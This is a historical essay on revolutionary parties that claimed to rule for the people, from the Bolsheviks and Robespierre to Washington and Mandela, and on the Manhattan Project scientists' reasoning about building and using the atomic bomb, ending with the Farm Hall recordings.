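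## Revolutionary parties that ruled in the people's name

Revolutionary parties have decided what was good for millions of people, and some held power long enough for historians to compare what they promised with what they did.

The best-known cases are a poor guide to how often such parties become oppressive, because people mostly study the ones that did. Suppose 50 revolutionary groups have taken power and 20 became oppressive. If historians write books about 16 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 30, someone who reads every book will think that 80 percent of such groups become oppressive, when the true figure is 40 percent.

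Case histories are better evidence of how a group changes over several years. Decrees and speeches preserve the reasons its leaders gave at the time, and sometimes their colleagues' warnings. If colleagues with the same information foresaw the result, the leaders could have foreseen it too. But every large movement contains people who predict disaster, and historians tend to remember the ones who were right.

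### A party that knew the workers' interests

The Bolsheviks began as one wing of the Russian Social Democrats, an illegal Marxist party. They became the model of a *vanguard party*, a small, disciplined party that claims to know and serve the interests of a class or people better than they do. Their leader, Vladimir Lenin, argued in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would only form trade unions, fight their employers and press for labour laws. He said that socialist theory came from educated people of the propertied classes, such as Marx and Engels, and that someone had to bring it to the workers "from without".

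This was a common view among Marxists. Lenin supported it with a long quotation from Karl Kautsky, one of the most respected socialists in Europe, and added that workers should be helped to become theorists. O'Toole, who defends the book, complains that such passages have been "a godsend" to people who want to portray Lenin as an elitist. The tsar's police were also arresting the leaders of workers' study circles faster than anyone could replace them, which was a good reason for having a small and secretive party.

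Still, a party that believes this can dismiss any worker who disagrees with it as someone who does not yet understand his own interests and needs educating. If it also takes workers' agreement as confirmation that it is right, nothing they say can lower its opinion of itself.

In 1904 Leon Trotsky, then 24 and an opponent of Lenin within the same movement, saw the danger early. His *Our Political Tasks* describes how the party's St Petersburg committee helped radical intellectuals expel two reactionaries from a congress on technical education. The city's workers heard about this afterwards from a party propagandist, and one of them asked, "But what are we going to do now?" Trotsky thought the committee had acted in the workers' place. It should have discussed the congress with them beforehand and collected their signatures, so that the demand for the expulsions would have been their own.

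Trotsky predicted that this habit would lead the party's organisation to substitute itself for the party, then the Central Committee to substitute itself for the organisation, and finally a dictator to substitute himself for the Central Committee. Elsewhere in the pamphlet, he mocked "Maximilien Lenin", after the French revolutionary Robespierre, as a man convinced that the party would flourish if only he were not surrounded by intrigue. Trotsky also wanted a future socialist government to choose between economic and political methods through open competition and long disputes, as his biographer Tony Cliff recounts.

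Few people have described the danger better than Trotsky did in 1904, but he did not expect to face the temptation himself. He assumed that the Social Democrats would be in opposition in a free Russia. His insight did not stop him from joining the Bolsheviks in 1917, helping to lead their seizure of power and going on to build their army. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum's *State-Building* quotes him writing in 1920 that "Red terror" could not in principle be distinguished from armed insurrection.

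### Ten days in power

In the late summer of 1917, while hiding from the government he would soon overthrow, Lenin described in *The State and Revolution* how socialists would rule. He promised that every official would be elected, earn an ordinary workman's wage and be subject to dismissal at any time. Administration would become simple enough for anyone who could read and do basic arithmetic. Lenin wrote that the majority would still need to use force, but only against a small minority of exploiters. He therefore expected far less bloodshed than in putting down risings of slaves or labourers, and thought the people could suppress the exploiters "almost without a 'machine'".

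The book also openly defends dictatorship. It calls for organising "the vanguard of the oppressed as the ruling class" and crushing the exploiters' resistance by force, and it leaves open when the state would wither away. Readers were therefore warned of dictatorship, but Lenin forecast a dictatorship of the many over the few, which would need little violence and whose officials the people could dismiss.

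The Bolsheviks seized power on 7 November 1917 (dates follow the modern calendar) in the name of the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. They formed a government on their own and restricted the opposition press. On 17 November, the soviets' Central Executive Committee, a kind of parliament, argued over the restrictions. Some Bolsheviks joined the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with mainly peasant support, in objecting. To people who had grown up under the tsar's censors, the restrictions looked like a betrayal. Trotsky defended them as an emergency measure, and Lenin defended them as a way to weaken the capitalists, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship* (1917).

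Several members of the government resigned at the end of that debate. In *Disintegration of the Soviet Government*, Nogin, Rykov and colleagues (1917) called for a coalition of all the socialist parties in the soviets. They warned that a purely Bolshevik government "can maintain itself only by means of political terror", and would drive ordinary workers out of political life and end in an "irresponsible regime". Alexander Shliapnikov, the commissar of labour, agreed with their assessment but thought it wrong to resign.

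Five members of the party's Central Committee, about a quarter of it, also resigned. In *Resignations from the Bolshevik Central Committee*, Zinoviev and Kamenev (1917) and the other three wrote that the leading group was acting against the will of many workers and soldiers. They pointed out that they were leaving "at the moment of victory", when staying would have been to their advantage.

These critics supported the revolution, had worked with Lenin for years and had the same information he did. Within ten days of the seizure of power, they had correctly predicted the terror. Lenin called them deserters. He did bring three Left Socialist Revolutionaries into the government in December, but they resigned in March 1918 in protest at the peace treaty with Germany.

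### The Assembly the Bolsheviks had asked for

Almost every Russian party, including the Bolsheviks, had called for an elected Constituent Assembly to settle the country's future. Cliff, who sympathised with the Bolsheviks, argues that they were unprepared for a conflict between the Assembly and the soviets. If he is right, they were sincere when they campaigned for the Assembly.

Voting began on 25 November 1917. The Socialist Revolutionaries won about half of 42 million votes and the Bolsheviks 24 percent, according to Siegelbaum, in *Constituent Assembly*. Two years later Lenin (1919) analysed returns from 54 of the 79 constituencies and found almost the same share for his own party, 25 percent, against 58 percent for the Socialist Revolutionaries of all nationalities. His figures also show how much the result varied from place to place:

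| | Bolsheviks | Russian Socialist Revolutionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow city | 50% | 8% |
| Petrograd city | 45% | 16% |
| Army and navy | 38% | 43% |
| Volga and Black Earth provinces | 16% | 70% |
| Siberia | 10% | 75% |

The Bolsheviks could fairly claim to speak for most industrial workers. But most Russians were peasants, and most peasants had voted for someone else.

In December, before the Assembly met, Lenin (1917) argued in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* that the election result should not bind the government. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up joint lists of candidates, so peasants could not vote separately for the party's left wing, which backed the new government. He also argued that most voters could not yet have understood what the November revolution meant, and that soviets were a higher form of democracy than any parliament. Citing these points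 and a counter-revolutionary revolt that had begun in the south, he concluded that the revolution's interests stood above the Assembly's "formal rights", and he rebuked "a few Bolshevik leaders" who disagreed.

Some of this was reasonable. The split was real, and Siegelbaum notes that the new government's decrees on peace and land had made the Assembly less important to many workers and soldiers. But the obvious remedy was a new election. Lenin did propose a way of holding one, but only if the Assembly first accepted soviet rule and the government's policies on peace, land and workers' control, which were the main things it had been elected to decide.

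About 700 delegates to Russia's Constituent Assembly met for a single session on 18 January 1918. Soldiers told them to adjourn, and Red Guards kept them from coming back. The next day, Lenin told the Central Executive Committee that the people had wanted the Assembly but had soon realised what it was, so the government was "fulfilling the will of the people" by dispersing it. Stroev, from a small rival socialist group, answered that the Left Socialist Revolutionaries had lost faith in the Assembly in about an hour and a half, but the people could hardly have done so. The Bolshevik David Riazanov also said one day was too short for anyone to judge. He and Solomon Lozovskii voted against the dissolution, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918).

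In 1919 Lenin rejected his critics' view that socialists should win a majority before taking power. He argued that the workers must take power first and then use it to win "the sympathy of the majority". He believed the Bolsheviks had done this within hours by giving the peasants land. The policy may well have won over many peasants, but his theory meant that no lost election could count against the party's right to rule, because the party could always say it had not finished persuading people.

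Events in the spring of 1918 tested his argument about the soviets. The Mensheviks (the other wing of the Social Democrats) and the Socialist Revolutionaries won several provincial soviet elections. Siegelbaum's *Destruction of the Non-Bolshevik Left* recounts that higher soviet bodies annulled the results. In June the Central Executive Committee expelled the Mensheviks and the Right Socialist Revolutionaries and told local soviets to do the same. The leaders had dispersed the Assembly on the ground that soviets better expressed the workers' will, but now they overruled the soviets too.

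### The Cheka

The government created a political police force, the Cheka, on 20 December 1917, four weeks before the Assembly met. Under its founding decree, reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Establishment of the Cheka* (1917), it was to make "preliminary investigation only" and bring suspects before a revolutionary tribunal. Its first head, Felix Dzerzhinsky, had spent years in the tsar's prisons or in exile. He had learned his trade from the tsar's secret police, and the Cheka took over its methods and some of its staff.

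The limit did not last. After an attempt on Lenin's life in August 1918, the Cheka shot thousands of people, many without trial. The government appointed the Cheka's members under a decree of that November, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *All-Russian Cheka Created* (1918). No independent body therefore chose the people who decided who counted as an enemy.

In *Why the Cheka was Created*, Martin Latsis (1921), one of the Cheka's leaders, defended it by describing a government under attack from officials who sabotaged its work, army officers who staged risings and railwaymen who planned a strike. In a speech to Cheka staff, Lenin (1918) acknowledged that friends as well as enemies often attacked the organisation, and said it was natural for people with such a hard job to make mistakes. He treated abuses as errors in carrying out a good policy. Isaac Steinberg (1953),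 a Left Socialist Revolutionary who had served as commissar of justice in the coalition, thought the policy itself was dangerous. In *The Workshop Of The Revolution*, he called a December 1917 decree against the Kadets, the main liberal party, "almost an invitation to terror".

### A friendly critic in a German prison

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, admired the Bolsheviks and wanted a similar revolution in Germany. She wrote *The Russian Revolution*, an essay about them, in prison in 1918, and her colleague Paul Levi published it in 1922, three years after her murder. She did not question Lenin's intentions. She thought nobody understood better than he did that socialism required ordinary people to change and take the initiative, but that he was "completely mistaken in the means he employs".

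In "The Russian Revolution", Rosa Luxemburg argued that Lenin and Trotsky ruled as if the party had a "ready-made formula" for socialism in its pocket, when in her view it had only a few signposts, most of them about what to abolish. Nobody knew in advance how to run a socialist economy, so a government would have to try things, and it could learn which ones failed only if people were free to say so. This was her practical reason for the sentence that made the essay famous, "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently." Without elections and a free press, she predicted, public life would die out, and a dozen able leaders would rule while selected workers came to meetings to applaud them.

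In Luxemburg's account, a government can lose its ability to judge its own results even if its aims stay the same. She included herself in the warning, writing that all socialists would have to grope their way forward "when we get to the same point". She accused both the Bolsheviks and Kautsky, who had become their critic, of treating dictatorship and democracy as opposites. Savran, in *Rosa Luxemburg and the Russian Revolution*, argues that she changed her mind on the main issues during the German revolution a few months later. That would not affect the accuracy of her earlier prediction.

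### Kronstadt and the ban on factions

By the end of 1920 the Bolsheviks had beaten the main White armies in the civil war, but the economy had collapsed and peasants were in revolt over the seizure of their grain. Workers in Petrograd went on strike, and in March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, a naval base near the city, rebelled after hearing that the government was repressing the strikes. The sailors had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917. They now demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners.

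The Bolsheviks had promised much of this four years earlier. The government called the rising a counter-revolutionary plot and sent troops across the frozen sea to crush it. The leaders had some cause for fear, since the ice would soon melt and a hostile fleet could then have reached the base, but they had put down a revolt for freely elected soviets while claiming to act for the workers.

About 300 delegates, including members of groups that opposed the leadership, left the party's Tenth Congress to join the assault. The congress replaced the seizure of grain with a tax, a large concession to the peasants, but made no such concession on political power. It banned organised factions within the party and condemned the Workers' Opposition, which wanted trade unions to run industry. One of the group's leaders, Shliapnikov, had endorsed the warning about terror in 1917. Trotsky, who had coined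 the term "substitutionism" as a criticism seventeen years earlier, now defended the practice. He accused the Workers' Opposition of making a fetish of democracy, and argued that the party was entitled to keep its dictatorship even when it clashed with the workers' passing moods.

Another delegate, Karl Radek, said he sensed that the ban might one day be turned against its supporters, but he backed it anyway because the party was in danger. Joseph Stalin later used it to defeat Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev. By 1940, Zinoviev and Kamenev had been executed, a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky, and Radek had died in a labour camp.

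### War, doctrine or ambition

Many historians explain the dictatorship mainly by the civil war, which put the Bolsheviks in real danger. In June 1918, their opponents set up a government at Samara in the name of the Constituent Assembly, protected by Czechoslovak troops. Victor Serge writes in *Year One of the Russian Revolution* that people were massacring Bolsheviks in the streets as this happened. Foreign armies landed at several ports. A government in that position would probably have censored newspapers and jailed opponents whatever it thought of itself.

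The war can only partly explain what the Bolshevik leaders did. They refused a coalition, closed newspapers, founded the Cheka and dispersed the Assembly before the fighting became general, although a revolt had begun in the south. They banned factions after the main White armies had lost. A defender can reply that they took the early measures because they foresaw the war, and banned factions because they feared another. But refusing a coalition also made war more likely by driving other socialists into opposition, as their own colleagues had warned them.

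The Bolsheviks' stated doctrine explains much of what they did, but not all of it. Lenin had defended dictatorship in print, so perhaps he did not misjudge himself and merely held a harmful ideal. That would explain the treatment of landowners and liberals. But the doctrine justified force against exploiters, so it does not explain why the party annulled workers' votes or attacked the Kronstadt sailors. To apply it to workers, the leaders had to believe that workers who opposed them were not speaking for the working class. That belief depended on trusting their own judgement over the workers' in every dispute.

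The leaders may also have simply wanted power. *What's the context?* (2017), from History of Government, a blog by British government historians, reports that Lenin had already concluded that he would need a coercive organisation to neutralise political opposition. If he said otherwise in public, he was deceiving others rather than himself. Cliff recounts that Trotsky once suspected Lenin of deciding that the party needed an "iron hand" and that only his own would do. However, Lenin had spent most of his adult life in exile or hiding, with little prospect of office, and he lived modestly once he had it. This rules out greed as his motive, but he could still have wanted to command.

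The ban on factions is harder to explain by ambition. Ambitious people who expected their colleagues to be equally ambitious would have kept some means of defence. Most of the delegates gave theirs up, apparently because they trusted whoever would control the Central Committee to use the ban for the good of the revolution. They overestimated how faithful their own group would remain to its aims, and many of them were killed as a result.

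In notes dictated in the winter of 1922 to 1923, when he was seriously ill, Lenin himself wrote that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully enough. He proposed replacing Stalin with someone more patient and polite, and adding dozens of workers to the Central Committee. He did not propose letting anyone outside the party remove it from power. He was still mostly looking for better rulers, which Popper thought was the wrong approach.

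We can't tell from this how much of the harm came from sincere error, because most of the surviving explanations are speeches and articles written to persuade, and a liar would have used the same words. The war explains much of the violence, and the doctrine explains the decision to rule by force. But neither explains why the leaders were confident that their rule would stay mild and honest when nobody else could end it. They treated contrary evidence as disloyalty, even when it came from people they knew well.

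### Virtue and terror in France

Robespierre's change of mind about killing fits the evolutionary account of the honest revolutionary. In 1791 he asked the French National Assembly to abolish the death penalty, but in December 1792 he made an exception for the deposed king. By February 1794 he belonged to the twelve-man Committee of Public Safety, which governed France during a war against much of Europe. That month he told the Convention, the elected legislature, that a revolutionary government needed both virtue and terror, because terror was deadly without virtue and virtue was powerless without terror. He defined terror as swift, severe and inflexible justice, and therefore as a product of virtue.

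By this argument, terror is justice only if the people using it are virtuous, and otherwise it is murder. Their justification for violence therefore depends on their opinion of themselves.

The Law of 22 Prairial, which Robespierre defended in the Convention on 10 June 1794, put the idea into practice. It denied defence lawyers to people accused before the Revolutionary Tribunal and let jurors convict without hearing witnesses if they had other proof, including "moral" proof. The only verdicts allowed were acquittal and death. Courts use lawyers and witnesses partly because honest jurors make mistakes, so the law made sense only if patriotic jurors hardly ever made them. The tribunal in Paris had sentenced about 1,250 people to death in the previous fifteen months, and it condemned nearly 1,400 in the next seven weeks. Part of the rise came from a decision to send suspects from the provinces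 to Paris. But the executions continued at this rate even as the danger of invasion receded after France's major victory at Fleurus on 26 June.

Robespierre had also heard objections from a friend. Camille Desmoulins, a schoolmate, called for a committee of clemency in December 1793 and was guillotined the following April. In his last great speech, Robespierre said he knew only two parties, good citizens and bad ones. Trotsky thought the Jacobins, Robespierre's party, combined absolute faith in an idea with "total distrust towards real men", which describes the Bolsheviks of 1921 at least as well. But Robespierre did not rule alone. Some of the colleagues who overthrew him that July had been at least as violent, and it suited them to blame him for everything.

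### Leaders who gave power up

George Washington and Nelson Mandela are the usual counterexamples, and they are useful because both men correctly predicted how they would behave. When Washington took command of the American army in 1775, he said he did not think himself equal to the job, and he assured New York's provincial congress that his soldiers were still citizens and looked forward to going home. In March 1783 unpaid officers at Newburgh considered defying Congress, and Washington talked them out of it. He resigned his command that December. In 1796 he announced that he would not seek a third term as president, although he would almost certainly have won.

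Circumstances made the first of these decisions easier. By December 1783 most of the army had gone home, Congress had no money, and thirteen states with their own militias would have resisted a military ruler. Americans also distrusted standing armies and admired Cincinnatus, the Roman who was said to have left his farm to save the state and then gone back to farming. Washington knew that he would be famous for doing the same. In 1796 he was tired, and newspapers were attacking him. But he had also wanted to retire in 1792, and had asked Madison to draft a farewell address. Rivals who agreed on little else persuaded him that the country needed him, so for four years he accepted a mild form of selection reasoning, while an election and Congress restrained him.

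Washington's conduct at home reflects worse on his character. He gave up power over citizens who could have resisted him, but for as long as he lived he kept absolute power over the people enslaved on his estate, who could not. As president he moved enslaved servants in and out of Pennsylvania so that they could not claim freedom under its laws. In 1796, the year of his farewell address, a young woman named Ona Judge escaped from his household, and he tried for years to get her back. His will provided for freeing the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

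Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994, after 27 years in prison. He said early on that he would serve only one of the two terms the constitution allowed, and he left in 1999. He was 80 by then, and he was handing power to a colleague rather than an opponent, because his party, the African National Congress, had just won another large majority. A better test of his willingness to accept limits on his power came in 1995, when the new Constitutional Court struck down changes he had made to local election law and he immediately and publicly accepted the ruling. The court existed because his party and the white government had negotiated a constitution in which neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill.

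Robert Mugabe, in neighbouring Zimbabwe, had also led a liberation movement and spent years in prison, and when he won power in 1980 he surprised his enemies by calling for reconciliation. Within a few years his troops were killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, and he stayed in office until the army forced him out in 2017. His character may well have been worse than Mandela's, but he also faced fewer obstacles, because his party had its own victorious guerrilla army and soon had the votes to rewrite the constitution.

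One way to separate a leader's character from his circumstances is to look at less admirable people who later held the same office. American presidents kept to Washington's two-term limit until 1940, though few were as admirable as he was. In South Africa, the African National Congress pushed out Thabo Mbeki in 2008 and Jacob Zuma in 2018. Both left peacefully, though neither wanted to go and Zuma faced serious accusations of corruption. When the party lost its majority in 2024, it shared power with its rivals. Mandela may have helped establish the habit of giving up power peacefully, but by then it no longer depended on a leader like him.

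## Atomic scientists in the Second World War

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs gave their governments a power that no state had ever held, though they never governed anyone themselves. They began the work because they thought the bomb would be safer with their side than with Hitler's, and leaders of AI companies have since applied that precedent to themselves. Before the bomb was used, many of the scientists also wrote down what they thought should happen to it, so historians don't have to rely only on memoirs.

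### A bomb to deter a bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realised that the process might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter said that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked for faster research and a secure supply of uranium.

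In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum to the British government. They calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could destroy the centre of a large city. Because radioactive dust would probably kill many civilians, they thought the bomb might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They recommended making it anyway, because they believed that no shelter could protect people against a German bomb and that the best defence would be a threat to retaliate with a similar bomb.

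Frisch and Peierls's reasoning about who should have the bomb was unusually sound. They did not have to think highly of themselves, since the Nazi government had already shown what it did with lesser powers. They also did not have to trust their own side with a monopoly, because they aimed to prevent a German one. But the argument held only while Germany might get a bomb.

For most of the war, the Allies had good grounds for thinking Germany might build an atomic bomb. HistoryNet recounts that German physicists had begun research on uranium two years before the Americans and had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after an Allied attack. According to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for the heavy water was to cause a chain reaction in uranium. The Last Word on Nothing's *Farm Hall* (2013) quotes a physicist's wife on the mood of the Manhattan Project,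 the American effort to build the bomb: "Germans are working on it; hurry! hurry! hurry!"

### The reason goes and the work continues

The officials in charge had other uses in mind well before Germany's defeat. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes minutes from May 1943 in which the project's Military Policy Committee favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. The committee preferred Japan to Germany because the Japanese would learn less from a bomb that failed to explode. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had joined the project to prevent a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that Groves was betraying an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand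 every day.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The Germans had got about as far as the Americans in 1940. When Rotblat learned that they had abandoned the bomb, he asked to leave the project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

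Some of his colleagues did not know what Alsos had found, which makes their decision to stay easier to defend. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, *The Franck Report*, 1945). Even Groves was not fully satisfied until April 1945, when his men found nearly 1,100 tons of uranium ore in Germany. Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) quotes him reporting that the find seemed to rule out a German bomb "definitely".

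After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, nobody could still be working to deter Hitler, and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Byers found that few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, said ruefully near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Groves had considered the question before the surrender. In a record of a conversation on 27 March, he noted that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". He also said that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

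Rotblat later wrote down the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others would put off that debate until the war was over, because the bomb might save many American lives by ending it quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, while the majority had no moral scruples about the work and left others to decide how it would be used.

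If Rotblat was right about the majority, they weren't relying on their own benevolence, so they weren't overrating it. The claim fits the conscientious minority better. Those who put off the debate until after the test on 16 July left themselves three weeks before the bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima on 6 August. They may have kept their good aims throughout but misjudged how much they could do later to achieve them.

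The hope of shortening the war was a serious reason, and new facts can justify new reasons. Thousands of people were dying in the Pacific, and the weapon was nearly ready. But Frisch and Peierls had recommended a bomb that their own side might never use, and five years later many scientists were finishing one for use against a country that could not build its own. Continuing required no new decision, so they could easily replace one reason with another without asking whether the second would have persuaded them to begin.

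Rotblat's colleagues could not learn much from his example. When he asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had met someone in Santa Fe without clearing it with security, but he could easily refute the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

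Rotblat was writing forty years later and had left the project himself, so he may have been too hard on those who stayed. But he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave any differently if a similar situation arose, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts".

### The scientists' advice in June and July 1945

By early summer 1945 the argument had moved from whether to build the bomb to how to use it. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, agreed to recommend using it against Japan as soon as possible.

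Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, a refugee from Germany, disagreed. The laboratory had finished its main work, and people there had more time to think. The group's report of 11 June proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon and had not used it. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

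Franck and colleagues hardly mentioned the suffering of Japanese civilians. Their main concern was a nuclear arms race, which they thought only international control could prevent. They argued that a country that had secretly built an atomic bomb and then suddenly used it would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. They were asking how outsiders would judge America's intentions, a question that groups confident of their own goodness easily overlook. If international control proved out of reach, they advised against even demonstrating the bomb for the time being, so that the United States could lengthen its lead.

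Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the Franck Report to Stimson with a covering note that played it down. Byers points out that Compton wrongly said it left out two considerations in favour of military use. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) doubts that Stimson ever saw the report.

The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, answered on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* by Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), the panel wrote that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and ask how they could cooperate. The Committee accepted the panel's conclusion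 on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. It decided that President Truman should tell the Soviets only that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

Compton and colleagues added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems. Yet their firm finding that no alternative was acceptable was largely a military and political judgement. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They did not know whether Japan might surrender without an invasion, so they could not say how many lives the bomb would save.

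In July Compton asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions polled:

| Proposed use of the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
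| An experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Secrecy, and no use in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim a majority. The first three options allowed full military use at least as a last resort, and 87 percent of voters chose one of them. But 85 percent chose something other than using the bomb in the most effective way. How many voters accepted what happened at Hiroshima depends on what they meant by "a military demonstration in Japan". The figure is 61 percent if they pictured a bomb on a city, but might be as low as 15 percent if they pictured a remote naval base. The ballot did not define the phrase, and nobody asked the voters what they had in mind.

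Szilard wanted scientists to object on moral grounds. His first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. He then rewrote it to win more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused to surrender. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

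The signers recalled that the original reason for the work was fear of a German atomic attack, and they saw that this reason no longer applied after Germany's defeat. They also told Truman that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint", and that breaking it would damage the country's moral position in other people's eyes and in its own.

In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which accompanied an earlier draft of the petition, Szilard (1945) observed that many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. He wrote that Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting, while the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. Few groups at war judge themselves by the standard they apply to the enemy. Szilard slightly underestimated the scientists' risk. The authorities kept lists that marked each signer as "Important"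 or "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who has published the documents, thinks they used the lists for retaliation.

According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Advice without power

The scientists' power ended once the bomb worked. Until then they could have slowed the project by leaving in large numbers, but they could not choose the target or the date. The four men on the Scientific Panel only advised the Interim Committee, which only advised Stimson and Truman. Byers reports that historians believe Truman decided to use the bomb on 1 June, after meeting James Byrnes, soon to be his secretary of state. If they are right, that was ten days before the Franck Report and more than six weeks before Szilard's final petition.

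This weakens the case as evidence about how power affects people. The Chicago dissenters had nothing to give up by recommending restraint, so they were not restraining themselves. We can't tell what Franck or Szilard would have advised as secretary of war, with casualty estimates arriving daily. The scientists closest to the decision did favour using the bomb, and nearness to power may have changed their judgement. But officials had also picked them for the panel, and Compton already believed in America's mission. Four people are too few to tell these explanations apart.

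Some scientists and engineers were also officials. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the engineer Vannevar Bush, the chemist James Conant and the physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, as members of the Interim Committee. These men had more influence than anyone at Chicago, but they held it as administrators.

The officials and their closest advisers are better evidence of overrated benevolence, though they were judging their whole country rather than their own small group. Byers recounts that Arthur Compton once asked Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, and challenged Compton to name any agency that could do more "for the service of man" than the United States. Compton told the story as praise. In 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs, set up quickly while America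 still had its monopoly, and called this an obligation that went with "the power God has seen fit to give us".

Groves's reply implies that an American official never has to choose between the United States and mankind, because the United States is always the best instrument for serving mankind. Byrnes was less high-minded. Szilard recalled him saying that possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe. That was an ordinary calculation of national advantage, and it can be explained without self-deception.

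Historians still dispute whether the bombing was justified, but that is a separate question, because an official could have overrated his country's goodness and still made the right decision about Hiroshima. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Others doubt this, and every month of war also killed people.

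The scientists' main error was to treat their own intentions as a guide to how the bomb would be used. From 1939 to 1945, Szilard consistently wanted to protect people from atomic attack. He was one of the first to argue for building the bomb and later one of the most persistent in arguing against its use. His intentions did not prevent its use, because by then the US government controlled it.

### Farm Hall

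The German physicists, by contrast, had to explain why they had not built a bomb. British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded them. One of them, Kurt Diebner, asked whether there were microphones. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German project, laughed and said their captors were too old-fashioned for that.

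When the German scientists held at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August, several at first refused to believe it. Otto Hahn, one of the two chemists who had discovered fission, was distressed at his part in it, and their British keeper calmed him with drink. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records that once the nine o'clock news had convinced them, they began to explain their own failure to build a bomb. They first gave practical reasons, saying that the Americans had employed a hundred times as many people and that Germany could not have spared that many. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men, by which he seems to have meant nerve.

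Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, then said he believed they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". He said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn answered that he didn't believe this, though he was thankful they had failed.

Weizsäcker kept changing his explanation. A little later he said that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, which would have left them no need to refuse on principle. Then he said they should not make excuses for failing, but "must admit" that they had not wanted to succeed, presenting the most flattering explanation as a confession. Karl Wirtz, another of the group, said that the Germans had made the discovery and not used it, whereas the Americans had used it.

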